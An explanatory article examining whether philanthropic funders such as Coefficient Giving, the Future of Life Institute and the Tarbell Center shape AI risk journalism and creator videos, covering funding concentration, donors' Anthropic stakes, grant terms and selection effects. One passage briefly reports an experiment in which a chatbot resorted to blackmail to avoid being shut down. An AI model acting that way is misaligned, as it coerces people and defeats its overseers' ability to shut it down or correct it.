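# Do philanthropic grants shape the editorial content of AI risk media?

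## Who pays for AI risk media, and what would count as shaping it?

AI risk media consists of journalism, videos, podcasts and newsletters that explain or investigate the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from job losses to human extinction. Some of it relies on subscriptions and advertising, and some depends on a small group of philanthropies and campaign groups whose main donors made their fortunes in technology and believe AI could do catastrophic harm. AI companies and their political allies argue that this money influences what the public reads and watches. The funders reply that they have no say in coverage.

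Funded AI coverage takes several forms. In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid the reporter. Tarbell places early-career journalists in newsrooms as fellows for several months, and it also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy and the AI companies. On YouTube, the British campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose planned to launch Machine Gods, a twice-weekly video podcast, with the American public broadcaster NPR in October 2026. Tarbell gave the show $480,000, as Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for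 AI journalism*.

These payments come with different conditions. A general support grant can be spent as the recipient likes. A restricted grant must be spent on a named subject, project or post. A newsroom fellowship is a restricted grant because it pays for one reporter on one beat. A sponsorship contract buys a particular piece of content, usually with agreed points or a review step, so the payer's influence on the content is part of the agreement. Most of the dispute concerns grants, where the funder disclaims any such influence.

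### The payers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health, not AI. Tuna compares AI with nuclear power, which she says the United States regulated nearly out of existence after early accidents. In her view, more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Coefficient Giving's communications director told Semafor, the news outlet Tani writes for, that AI has "enormous potential" and could also pose unprecedented risks.

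Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund relies on outside "recommenders" who read the applications and advise on who should get money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has done the job three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he describes having so little time that he relied on rules of thumb, even after working well beyond the required hours. Recommenders this short of time can hardly supervise what a grantee will later write, though the haste probably gives reputation and familiarity more weight in deciding who gets a grant.

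Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. FLI's digital media accelerator pays creators to make content about AI safety. It had funded 30 projects by the spring of 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

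ControlAI pays creators to reach a larger audience. The Inquirer found that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, says creators can close a "massive awareness gap." ControlAI is an advocate paying for a message and, unlike Tarbell, does not claim to be a journalistic organisation.

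Tarbell takes money from philanthropies and passes it on to journalists. Since 2022 it has placed fellows at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and others. In October 2026 it expanded from funding individuals to funding institutions, pledging $10 million for newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). One of its first two grants was for Machine Gods, and the other gave $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team. Reporters on that team need never deal with Coefficient Giving, which puts some distance between donor and story. But the arrangement also adds another organisation that has to renew its own funding every year or two.

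### How concentrated the money is

The money for AI risk media can come from a small number of funders, as Tarbell's does. Manifund, a platform that passes donations on to AI safety projects, runs Trace, a database of AI safety grants gathered from public sources. In the autumn of 2026, its entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* showed $25,993,457 from 17 grants and 11 funders.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
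|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Two donors thus account for 97% of the listed money, so the count of 11 donors makes the funding look more widely spread than it is. The count is also out of date. Six of the small donors gave a total of $28,650 through Manifund, and Tarbell returned that money in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's failed crypto business, according to a notice on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* fundraising page. Tarbell could afford the refund, which was about 0.1% of its listed income, but it could not return Coefficient Giving's money and stay anywhere near its present size.

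The figures are incomplete and inconsistent. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of civic technology projects, lists seven funders that are missing from Trace, but gives no amounts. More seriously, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, from September 2026, found only two awards to Tarbell in Coefficient's online archive, worth $3.7 million, while Trace lists five worth $23.1 million. Even with the lower figure in the table, Coefficient supplies more than half the total. Tarbell acknowledges that most of its funding as of 2025 came from Coefficient, so only the size of the dependence is in dispute. These figures don't represent the whole field, because other outlets and channels each have their own mix of income, and some have no grants at all.

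### The Anthropic stakes

Both of Tarbell's main donors invested early in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes directly with OpenAI. Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round, of $124 million, in May of that year. Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic also lists Tallinn as an investor in its next round, in 2022.

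Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which makes these stakes very valuable. Tallinn has not disclosed his holding, but CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, put it at 1.15% of the company, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, on an investment of about $60 million. Tallinn has admitted that although it is good to have a safety-minded AI company, backing one also spreads the technology he fears. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna told Forbes, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", and Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from them. Any gain goes to philanthropy, which removes the private motive, but how much the couple can give away still depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

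Critics connect these holdings to the media in two ways. The more common charge is that fear of AI leads to regulation, which favours the company that sells itself as the careful one. The Inquirer reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump make this argument about the AI safety movement in general. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The second charge appears in a Substack post by Kevin Bass, which drew nearly 5 million views in September 2026. Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity pays for Tarbell, and that Tarbell's "doom" coverage props up the equity. Protos reported the claim but had not checked it.

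The shareholdings are documented, but the loop is not. It requires that alarming coverage produces rules, that the rules hurt Anthropic less than its rivals, and that the donors pay for coverage with this in mind. Some of what they pay for counts against it. The pause that FLI called for in 2023 would have stopped Anthropic too, while Tallinn held shares in it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI", which would give them a good deal to lose from a real crackdown.

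The opposite worry comes from inside the movement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, told the Inquirer there was a real risk of safety advocates being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. For the media, the equivalent worry would be that grants make coverage too gentle on Anthropic. The two worries predict different coverage, so a critic who raises both needs to say which stories would count as evidence for each.

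The ties may also grow closer. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price, and that many employees are about to become rich. Some people at Anthropic have personal links to the existing funders. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports this and discloses in the same passage that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.

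### What would count as influence

Editorial independence is the power of a journalist or creator to choose subjects, sources, framing and conclusions without a funder's approval. Newsrooms usually protect it with a firewall, a rule that keeps the people who give or raise money out of decisions about content. In *Donors*, the newsroom Proof News adopts the Institute for Nonprofit News' standard wording: "We maintain a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue." Tarbell says it has a strict firewall.

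A funder could still affect content in four ways. The plainest is through grant conditions, which require or forbid something in the agreement itself. The choice of grantees also matters, because it determines whose scripts get made even if the funder never touches them. The renewal incentive puts pressure on grantees to please a funder whose next grant they need. Self-censorship occurs when grantees leave out or soften material for fear of a reaction, without anyone having asked them to.

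Grant conditions, the renewal incentive and self-censorship all lead to a direct effect, in which funding changes what a given person publishes. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced online creators, is a mild and fairly open example. It required fellows to devote 60% of their content during the programme to AI's impact on society. One fellow came from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books, and would presumably have kept making videos about novels otherwise. The condition changed the subject of the videos but did not determine what fellows said about it, and at least one of them, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI's effects on work and jobs, not catastrophe.

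Choosing grantees creates a selection effect, because funding changes who gets to publish even if nobody changes what they would have said. Suppose two reporters apply for a fellowship, one convinced that AI companies are dangerous and the other that the danger is overblown, and the funder picks the worried one. That reporter then writes with complete freedom and no donor interferes, but total coverage has still tilted a little toward worry. A firewall doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the funder has chosen.

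Both effects depend on what would have been published without the grant, which nobody can observe, and reasonable guesses differ. Mowshowitz, in a mostly friendly review of Tarbell reproduced on Trace, doubted whether people trying to do this kind of journalism need fellowships, given how much technology reporting there already is. If he is right, the fellows would have found other jobs and written similar things, and the money changed little. The newsletter Understanding AI had a Tarbell-supported reporter, Kai Williams, whose salary it later paid from subscription income, according to its *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. The grant may have created a post that subscribers then proved willing to fund, or the newsletter might have hired Williams anyway, and the switch to subscription income is consistent with both.

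The NBC case shows how hard it is to judge whether a grant shaped a real article. OpenAI complained to the network about who had paid the reporter, not about the facts. NBC added a disclosure because FLI, one of the groups named in the story, funds Tarbell. The connection may be less troubling than it looks, because FLI had provided under 1% of Tarbell's listed money, people familiar with the arrangement told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, and many technology desks would want a story about a large company threatening its critics. The grant may well have supplied a reporter with the time to get the story. That would be an effect of funding on the news, but different from a donor ordering a story.

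Agreement between funder and grantee is also weak evidence of influence on its own, because donors look for people who already share their concerns, so the agreement often comes before the money. Both may also be reacting to the same events. Tani notes that the news media in general had grown wary of AI amid stories of real-world harm, and most newsrooms have no grant from Coefficient Giving. Audiences can influence framing too. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety, described making a video's title more frightening to get more views. The video, about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

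A grantee's disagreement with its funder is also weaker evidence of editorial independence than it seems, because the grantee may criticise the funder's favourite company in one piece and quietly drop an idea for another article. Better evidence would come from comparing the same writer's work before and after a grant, funded and unfunded reporters on the same desk, or applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one.

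## What do funders write into their grants and contracts?

Funders and newsrooms publish their policies far more often than their agreements. This makes grant conditions hard to check, although they should be the easiest form of influence to check because they are written down. The known terms range from gifts with almost no conditions to contracts that forbid criticism of the payer, and the arrangements behind AI risk media fall between those extremes.

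### General support and the newsroom clause

One grant to NPR from the Mott Foundation, a Michigan charity, comes close to pure general support. Mott Foundation's *News and Information Programs* lists $250,000 for NPR's news and information service as a whole, from December 2025 to November 2027. NPR can spend that on a foreign correspondent or a sound engineer, for example. According to GIJN's *Strategies To Seek Funding For Investigative Journalism*, newsroom development officers would ideally take only long-term grants with no conditions, but few donors offer them. Grants tied to a foundation's own subjects are the common alternative, and they can change an outlet's mix of topics.

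The usual safeguard for donations tied to a topic is a clause from the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), an American association of nonprofit newsrooms. AJI, the institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, has adopted it. AJI may accept donations for coverage of particular topics, but it will "cede no right of review or influence of editorial content". A donor may therefore fund more stories about AI but has no right to review them before publication. The clause is a public promise by the newsroom, which the donor doesn't sign. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that INN vets its members for editorial independence and financial transparency, which gives the promise some force.

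Newsrooms adapt the wording. *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, from Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn scientific papers, has no sentence about topics and mentions only gifts for general support. The Trace, a newsroom that covers gun violence, is separate from Manifund's Trace database. It accepts money to cover particular topics, but its editorial staff choose the topics, and it shows no outsider a story before publication. Under ProPublica's *Gift Acceptance Practices*, no donor, including members of ProPublica's own board, may dictate subjects, require approval or get advance notice of a story.

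Leaving the choice of topics to staff does not fully prevent a donor from influencing coverage, because most newsrooms have more subjects they would like to cover than money to cover them. If the staff would like to cover ten subjects and a foundation offers to pay for one, they will probably start with that one.

INN's communications director told the Columbia Journalism Review that worries about donors are overblown, since people once had the same worries about advertisers and the industry learned to cope. But some newsrooms cope with advertisers by using a rule that they do not apply to foundations. Understanding AI's *Our advertising principles* lets sponsors back a broad topic such as education or robotics, but not choose angles or read stories early. It also bars sponsors from stories that touch their own industry or lobbying interests. Applied to philanthropy, that last rule would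 stop an AI safety funder from paying for coverage of AI safety, which is what such funders want to do. The defence of the looser standard is that a charity has no product to sell and few others would pay for the reporting. That is a fair defence for a health foundation that pays for health reporting, but a weaker one for a funder that also campaigns for particular laws, as FLI does.

### Tarbell's rules

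Tarbell takes money from donors and pays newsrooms, so it needs a barrier on each side. In *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), its executive director, Cillian Crosson, says that one firewall keeps donors out of the centre's work and another keeps the centre out of the newsrooms it pays. Crosson had earlier told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article in the Washington Examiner, reports that Tarbell's website makes the same promise and extends it to donors.

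Tarbell discloses every donor who gives more than $10,000. That threshold is higher than Retraction Watch's $5,000 a year or The Trace's $1,000, but it hides little because small donors provide only a small share of Tarbell's income. Disclosure is weaker at partner newsrooms, which Tarbell asks to disclose its support but leaves to decide for themselves. This respects their autonomy, but readers may not learn who funds a reporter's work.

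Tarbell also refuses money from the frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a partisan newsletter post by amuse on X from November 2026, states this rule plainly. The post is hostile to Tarbell, so its statement of the rule is probably reliable. It objects, accurately, that the ban covers the companies but not their shareholders. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and a rule against investors' money would cost Tarbell nearly all the income listed in Manifund's database. The rule as described would also let Tarbell accept gifts from Anthropic employees who have become rich since the company went public.

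Transformer, Tarbell's own newsletter, publishes the most detailed terms in the field. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders play no part in choosing stories and do not review or influence content, conclusions or framing. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and the newsletter takes no advertising. The document also states Transformer's belief that there is a "non-negligible" chance that society is close to transformative AI, which could bring society-wide risks. Transformer covers AI "through that lens", while promising a range of opinions beyond it. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, shares that concern, which makes the promise not to interfere easy to keep.

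The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* rules for 2027-28 give the host newsroom control of the work. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior reporters, and spend nine months in a newsroom, with a possible extension of a year. Host control is common in placement schemes. Report for the World, which places reporters in newsrooms abroad, gives the host sole editorial control and every publishing decision under its *Funding Guidelines*. Tarbell's scheme differs in being tied to a single beat.

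The fellowship also begins with a three-month, full-time course in the basics of AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. Tarbell designs the curriculum, so it decides what fellows read and whom they hear. The firewall has no effect during those months because the fellows have no stories yet to protect. There is no evidence that the course is slanted. Reporters new to the subject need teaching, and somebody has to choose the syllabus. Still, if Tarbell shapes what its fellows think about AI, it probably does so through this course rather than by contacting their editors later.

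### Paying for a beat, a desk or a show

With the institutional fund it announced in October 2026, Tarbell is moving into larger restricted grants. Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and that it had committed about $400,000 over four years. The new fund is 25 times that amount. Typical awards will run from $50,000 to $500,000, and a few projects may receive several million.

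Tarbell tells applicants in advance what it wants covered. Roush lists the priorities as accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, reports of incidents, explainers, AI's "transformative potential", developments in China, and the labour market. These are subjects rather than conclusions, and a reporter could write a favourable story under several of them, but the list leans towards scrutiny of companies. Recipients make the editorial decisions. An investigation into lobbying by AI safety groups would fit the wording, but Abu-Fadel describes the lobbying priority as covering the companies and the political groups aligned with them.

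A heated post by the newsletter amuse on X reports that Tarbell's published grant criteria favour stories that reach decision-makers and count "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of success. The newsletter calls this lobbying with bylines, but measuring impact is normal in investigative journalism, and ProPublica's declared mission is to spur reform. The criterion also doesn't specify which policy should change. It probably still favours stories that find a problem, because a story that finds a company breaking its safety promises can lead to a hearing, while one that finds a feared danger overblown usually leads to nothing.

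NPR received $250,000 each from Tarbell and the Mott Foundation, so comparing the two grants shows what a restriction does. NPR can use Mott's money anywhere in its news service, but must spend Tarbell's on the Power and Influence team's coverage of how AI meets politics and money. NPR accepts such restrictions from other funders too. The Sloan Foundation (2023), which funds science and economics, gave NPR $975,000 over three years for its economics podcasts Planet Money and The Indicator, with an expectation of more than 300 episodes a year. It granted the same amount for the same shows in 2026. Even if NPR spent the first grant on episodes alone, it would come to little more than $1,000 each, which is small enough that the shows can risk annoying the foundation.

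The hosts of Machine Gods, the podcast that received $480,000, are Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. They own and produce the show, while NPR licenses it and sells the sponsorships, according to NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026). NPR's editors do not check episodes before release. They review only excerpts that go into NPR's radio news programmes, and will review the radio version due in early 2027. So when Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to "the recipient newsroom", it leaves them to Newton and Roose.

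A firewall needs separate business and editorial staff, but Newton and Roose own the business, make the show and read out the advertisements. The sponsors include an AI app builder, a cybersecurity company and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that Coefficient Giving has also funded. Coefficient's money may therefore reach the programme both as a grant through Tarbell and, less directly, as advertising. McBride also notes that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which the hosts disclose. At Transformer, Tarbell's own newsletter, a reporter whose spouse worked for an AI company could not cover that company directly. Tarbell has not imposed that rule on the show, so its non-interference also means that grantees are not held to its own standards.

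Vox's Future Perfect is an older example of a foundation paying for a whole section. It started in 2018 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, to cover global poverty, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Early articles carried a label crediting the foundation with making them possible. The grant supported an outlook as well as a subject. Vox's journalists chose to ask how to do the most good, and that question tends to lead to coverage of large but uncertain dangers such as runaway AI.

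### Paying creators to raise awareness

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) openly uses its *Digital Media Accelerator* to raise awareness of AI safety and risk. On the program's page, FLI first argues that companies are racing recklessly towards AI they cannot control, then invites creators who share its aim. Examples of work it might fund include a YouTube explainer series, a daily AI news account on TikTok, a newsletter on new safety research, and a technology channel that wants to say more about risk. FLI is "especially eager" to support people who will cover the subject regularly.

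In September 2026 FLI narrowed its priorities to three topics: emerging harms and incidents, loss of control over advanced AI, and the industry's "race-to-replace", including "how we can pivot towards a more pro-human path". Tarbell's priorities include AI's potential and its effects on work, which a reporter could cover favorably or critically. FLI's priorities present their topics as problems, and the third also suggests a direction for the solution. A creator who thinks the race is a good thing could apply, but FLI seems unlikely to fund them.

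The only explicit condition on FLI's page for successful applicants is that they disclose the funding in a way that suits their platform. The page mentions no script review. FLI may not need one, because applicants describe the content they want to make and FLI picks the proposals it likes, so it approves the idea before any script exists. Tarbell also chooses among proposals for its reporting grants, but its applicants don't have an advocate's list of dangers to match their stories to.

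The Frame Fellowship's quota required 60% of a fellow's videos to be about AI's impact on society. A fellow who posted daily would make 56 videos over the eight weeks, about 34 of them on that subject, and could make the other 22 about anything. Acceptable subjects ranged from workplace automation to catastrophe, and a video on how AI helps dyslexic pupils would presumably have counted.

The fellows did hear a good deal of alarm about AI, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, joined a panel at the closing event on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. He told the audience that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports by saying he thinks "we might all die". Most of the dozen or so fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. As with Tarbell's course,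 the teaching may have shaped their videos more than the quota did, since the quota only required them to talk about AI, while the panel gave them ideas about what to say.

### Sponsorship

ControlAI pays for content, including collaborations that have produced videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and it sponsored the SciShow episode as a paid post. In ordinary online advertising, a sponsor pays for a minute of a video, writes or approves that minute, and has no stake in the rest. But when a campaign group sponsors an episode about its own cause, the whole episode bears on what the group wants viewers to believe.

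The most important thing to know about these deals is whether ControlAI sees scripts before publication, but its contracts are not public. Two facts suggest that it does not insist on its full message. The Inquirer found that videos backed by AI safety groups don't always discuss the direst forecasts, and that some simply explain how fast the technology is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. SciShow's Hank Green has also said he leans towards thinking it silly to fear that AI would kill us. But ControlAI may have agreed the talking points without asking presenters to share its beliefs, and it could reasonably want an accurate, mild episode for an audience of nearly two million.

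### A contract with real restrictions

Creator contracts can go much further. In August 2025 the technology magazine WIRED reported on Chorus, a nonprofit that offered left-leaning influencers up to $8,000 a month. According to *What the Chorus Creator Controversy Really Teaches Us*, from Shira's Newsletter, the contracts WIRED reviewed barred creators from disclosing their involvement without Chorus's explicit approval, required them to route political outreach and bookings through Chorus, and limited how they could use the money. The newsletter adds that almost all contracts in the creator business require approval before a creator can mention the partnership, so FLI's requirement that creators disclose its funding is unusually open.

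A Republican-led congressional inquiry later obtained paperwork from the programme. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Dark Money Group's Efforts*, from March 2026, influencers signed quarterly statements certifying that they had made nothing on Chorus's behalf, or with its resources, that "expressly advocated the election or defeat of" a candidate. The committee, led by political opponents, alleges that the contracts were an attempt to dodge campaign finance law. The certification does limit content, but its purpose seems to be the legal one of separating the programme from election spending.

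Participants said the contracts were stricter than the programme was in practice. According to the newsletter, whose author knows many of them, they said they were free to post what they liked, disclose their membership and approach politicians on their own, though only a few mentioned the programme on their own platforms. They described much of the alarming language as boilerplate that nobody enforced. The committee partly supports them, perhaps unintentionally, by complaining that numerous influencers appear to have broken the certification they signed. Contract wording can therefore overstate the payer's control, but the payer can still invoke an unenforced clause if the two sides fall out, and the creator knows this.

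None of the reported Chorus terms required creators to hold a particular opinion. In the commercial sector, Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reports that Suno, which makes software that generates songs, requires musicians in its incubator to promote the company and never criticise it. No known agreement in philanthropically funded AI risk media contains a similar requirement.

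### Who fixes what, and who reads it first

| Arrangement | What the payer fixes | Does the payer see the work first? |
|---|---|---|
| Mott grant to NPR | Support for the news service | No known right to |
| Tarbell fellowship | One reporter on the AI beat | No, by Tarbell's account |
| Tarbell grant to Machine Gods | A show about AI | No, by Tarbell's account |
| FLI accelerator | A topic, usually with a worried slant | It sees the proposal; script review unknown |
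| Frame Fellowship | 60% of output for eight weeks | Unknown |
| ControlAI sponsorship | A video on its cause; agreed points unknown | Unknown |
| Chorus | Secrecy, bookings, no electioneering with its resources | Unknown |
| Suno incubator | Praise, and no criticism | Unknown |

The known clauses in AI risk media specify subjects rather than messages. FLI comes closest to specifying a message, through the wording of its priorities. ControlAI's sponsorships may also specify one, but outsiders cannot check the terms. The "no" entries for Tarbell rest only on its own description of its rules. That description is credible, because about 20 newsrooms with their own editors would have to keep quiet if Tarbell broke the rules.

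Coefficient Giving's agreements with Tarbell are the most important unpublished documents, because nearly everything Tarbell does depends on them. They would show whether the money is general support or pays for named programmes, what results Tarbell has to report, and whether Coefficient can stop paying partway through. Tarbell's agreements with NPR and Machine Gods would show the same things about the money Tarbell gives them. A funder could have the right to withhold the second half of a grant without formally breaching any editorial firewall, and a page about editorial standards would not mention that right.

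## How much is settled by the choice of whom to fund?

The choice of grantees can tilt coverage even where a firewall holds, and some simple arithmetic shows how far.

Suppose 20 of the 40 reporters on a beat are worried about AI catastrophe. A funder then pays for 10 more, 8 of whom are worried. The worried share rises from 50% to 56% (28 of 50), although no reporter has changed their mind and all 50 could truthfully say that no donor had interfered with their copy.

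If the 10 new reporters had matched the existing beat, 5 would have been worried and the share would have stayed at 50%, so the whole tilt comes from three people. The tilt is noticeable only because the beat is small. On a beat of 400, the same 10 hires would move the share from 50% to 50.7%. The AI beat used to be close to the smaller size. Tarbell estimated in an old appeal to donors, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, that there were only a few dozen full-time AI reporters. The beat has surely grown since, but so has Tarbell, which had 24 fellows at work in November 2026, according to the partisan newsletter Amuse on X.

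The rise to 56% overstates the funder's effect if some of the 10 grantees would have covered AI anyway. Suppose 5 of them would have, including 4 who are worried. Without the grants, the beat would have had 24 worried reporters out of 45, or 53%, so the grants account for a little under three points. The share of grantees who are worried also depends on who applies, as well as on whom the funder chooses. If 80% of applicants are worried, a funder that chose at random would still end up with about 8 worried reporters in 10.

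### Who applies

Tarbell has recruited partly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing AI catastrophe as one of its main causes. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, its call for applicants to the class that started that June, describes the ideal applicants as people who want a career in journalism and "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It also says that people interested in reducing those risks have neglected journalism as a career. The call openly states a preference about outlook, but a mild one, because many people who think the extinction argument is silly are concerned about deepfakes or jobs.

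A year later, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, Tarbell asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and dropped the line about neglected careers. An optimist could apply under that wording. Someone who thinks the AI boom is mostly hype might still feel unwelcome, since they dispute that AI will be transformative.

The new wording came out in November 2025, the same autumn that OpenAI complained to NBC about a Tarbell fellow. Tarbell may have wanted a wider range of applicants, or it may have become more careful about how it sounded. Either way, people who found the fellowship elsewhere saw no such language. Opportunities for Africans, a listings site, advertised the same round as open to journalists interested in covering AI. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) states the goal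 for the 2027-28 class as giving newsrooms the capacity to cover "the most consequential technology of our time".

In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, posted on the same forum in October, operations director Sawyer Bernath (2025) wrote that Tarbell often funds reporting its staff disagree with, partly because the staff are probably wrong about some things. Bernath added that if Tarbell placed only "x-risk-pilled" journalists (people convinced that AI could cause human extinction), critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right!" Another, practical reason was that editors want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about extinction.

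The post was a job advertisement aimed at people who, like Bernath, take extinction risk seriously. Playing up the mission would have been tempting with that audience, so the account of restraint is fairly believable. But even if Tarbell limits the number of believers it chooses for fear of looking manipulative, it could still choose more of them than an ordinary newsroom would.

### The reporting grants

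Apart from the fellowship, Tarbell makes grants for individual stories. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* sets out the rules for the round that closed in March 2026. There were six focus areas:

- accountability reporting on the companies that build the most powerful models, including Anthropic
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in government and the military
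- AI's effects on work
- AI in China

Tarbell's suggested angles ranged from how companies test models for safety to AI's environmental footprint, which is hardly a special concern of its donors. The older appeal listed "Harms from AI" first among the interests, with examples from racial bias to biosecurity, while no heading in the 2026 list contains the word "harms". But the 2026 list has no heading for medicine, science or education. A reporter who wants to write about AI that reads scans well would have to present the piece as an explainer or a labour story, while a story about a company suspected of cutting corners fits the list's first heading exactly.

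Applicants could send up to three pitches, which a panel judged on impact, reach, experience and feasibility.

Impact means helping the public understand AI's risks, opportunities and effects on society and, by Amuse on X's account, prompting changes in policy.

Reach means established outlets with large audiences and, again according to the newsletter, readers with the power to make decisions. Otoibhi noted in *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* that Tarbell still preferred influential publications in July 2026. This criterion gives editors some say in who gets funded, because a winner may need a letter of interest from one before Tarbell pays. If Bernath is right about what editors want, the criterion steers grants towards ordinary subjects and away from extinction. It also puts small newsletters at a disadvantage, whatever their views.

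To judge experience, Tarbell looks for earlier reporting similar to the proposed project. This favours people who already cover the subject, so the grants probably change how much time those reporters have more than who covers it. Feasibility means a realistic budget and reporting plan, and it's hard to see how that would favour either side.

The panel of five journalists, which Creative Writing News calls independent, looks independent of the donors but less so of Tarbell. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Casey Newton's Platformer and Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI were both on Tarbell's list of host newsrooms for 2025, and Tarbell announced its grant to Newton's podcast seven months after the March round closed. The other two judges were Sharon Weinberger of The Wall Street Journal and Scott Rosenberg, formerly of Axios. As journalists, all five probably like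 stories that expose somebody, and that preference doesn't depend on donors.

### The fellowship

The fellowship matters more because it puts a person on the beat for nine months or longer. Applicants for the 2026 class first submitted a CV, short answers and up to three writing samples through a form that took under an hour. Those who advanced did a work task of two to three hours, meant to test whether they could excel in a newsroom covering AI. They then had a one-hour interview with Tarbell and one to three interviews with possible host newsrooms. The Tarbell Center is keeping the same order for 2027-28, with the work test in December and January, its own interviews by February, the newsrooms' interviews by March and a final decision in late March.

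Tarbell accepts few of its applicants. In 2023 it picked 5 fellows from more than 950 candidates, according to its early fundraising page on Manifund. Bernath's post mentions more than 2,000 applications to vet, and Amuse on X reports that Tarbell announced 21 new fellows in September 2026, which suggests a success rate of about 1%. If, say, 100 of those applicants could do the job well, most of them would be rejected, and selectors' small, unconscious preferences could decide who gets in.

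Tarbell's profile on Idealist, a listings site for nonprofits, says that it chooses whom to fund within its focus areas based on "merit and understanding, not ideological alignment". I see no reason to doubt that its staff mean this, but "understanding" is open to interpretation.

 

An interviewer who takes extinction risk seriously may honestly think the applicant who has read the literature on it is better informed, without asking any applicants what they believe.

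The best evidence that Tarbell selects for competence comes from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of its journalists have interviewed. In a review on Manifund, he wrote that they had read the papers, made fewer factual errors than their senior colleagues and pressed him on the limits of his work. Hobbhahn was sympathetic to Tarbell, since he was recommending a $10,000 donation to it at the time, but he was praising tough questioning of his own field.

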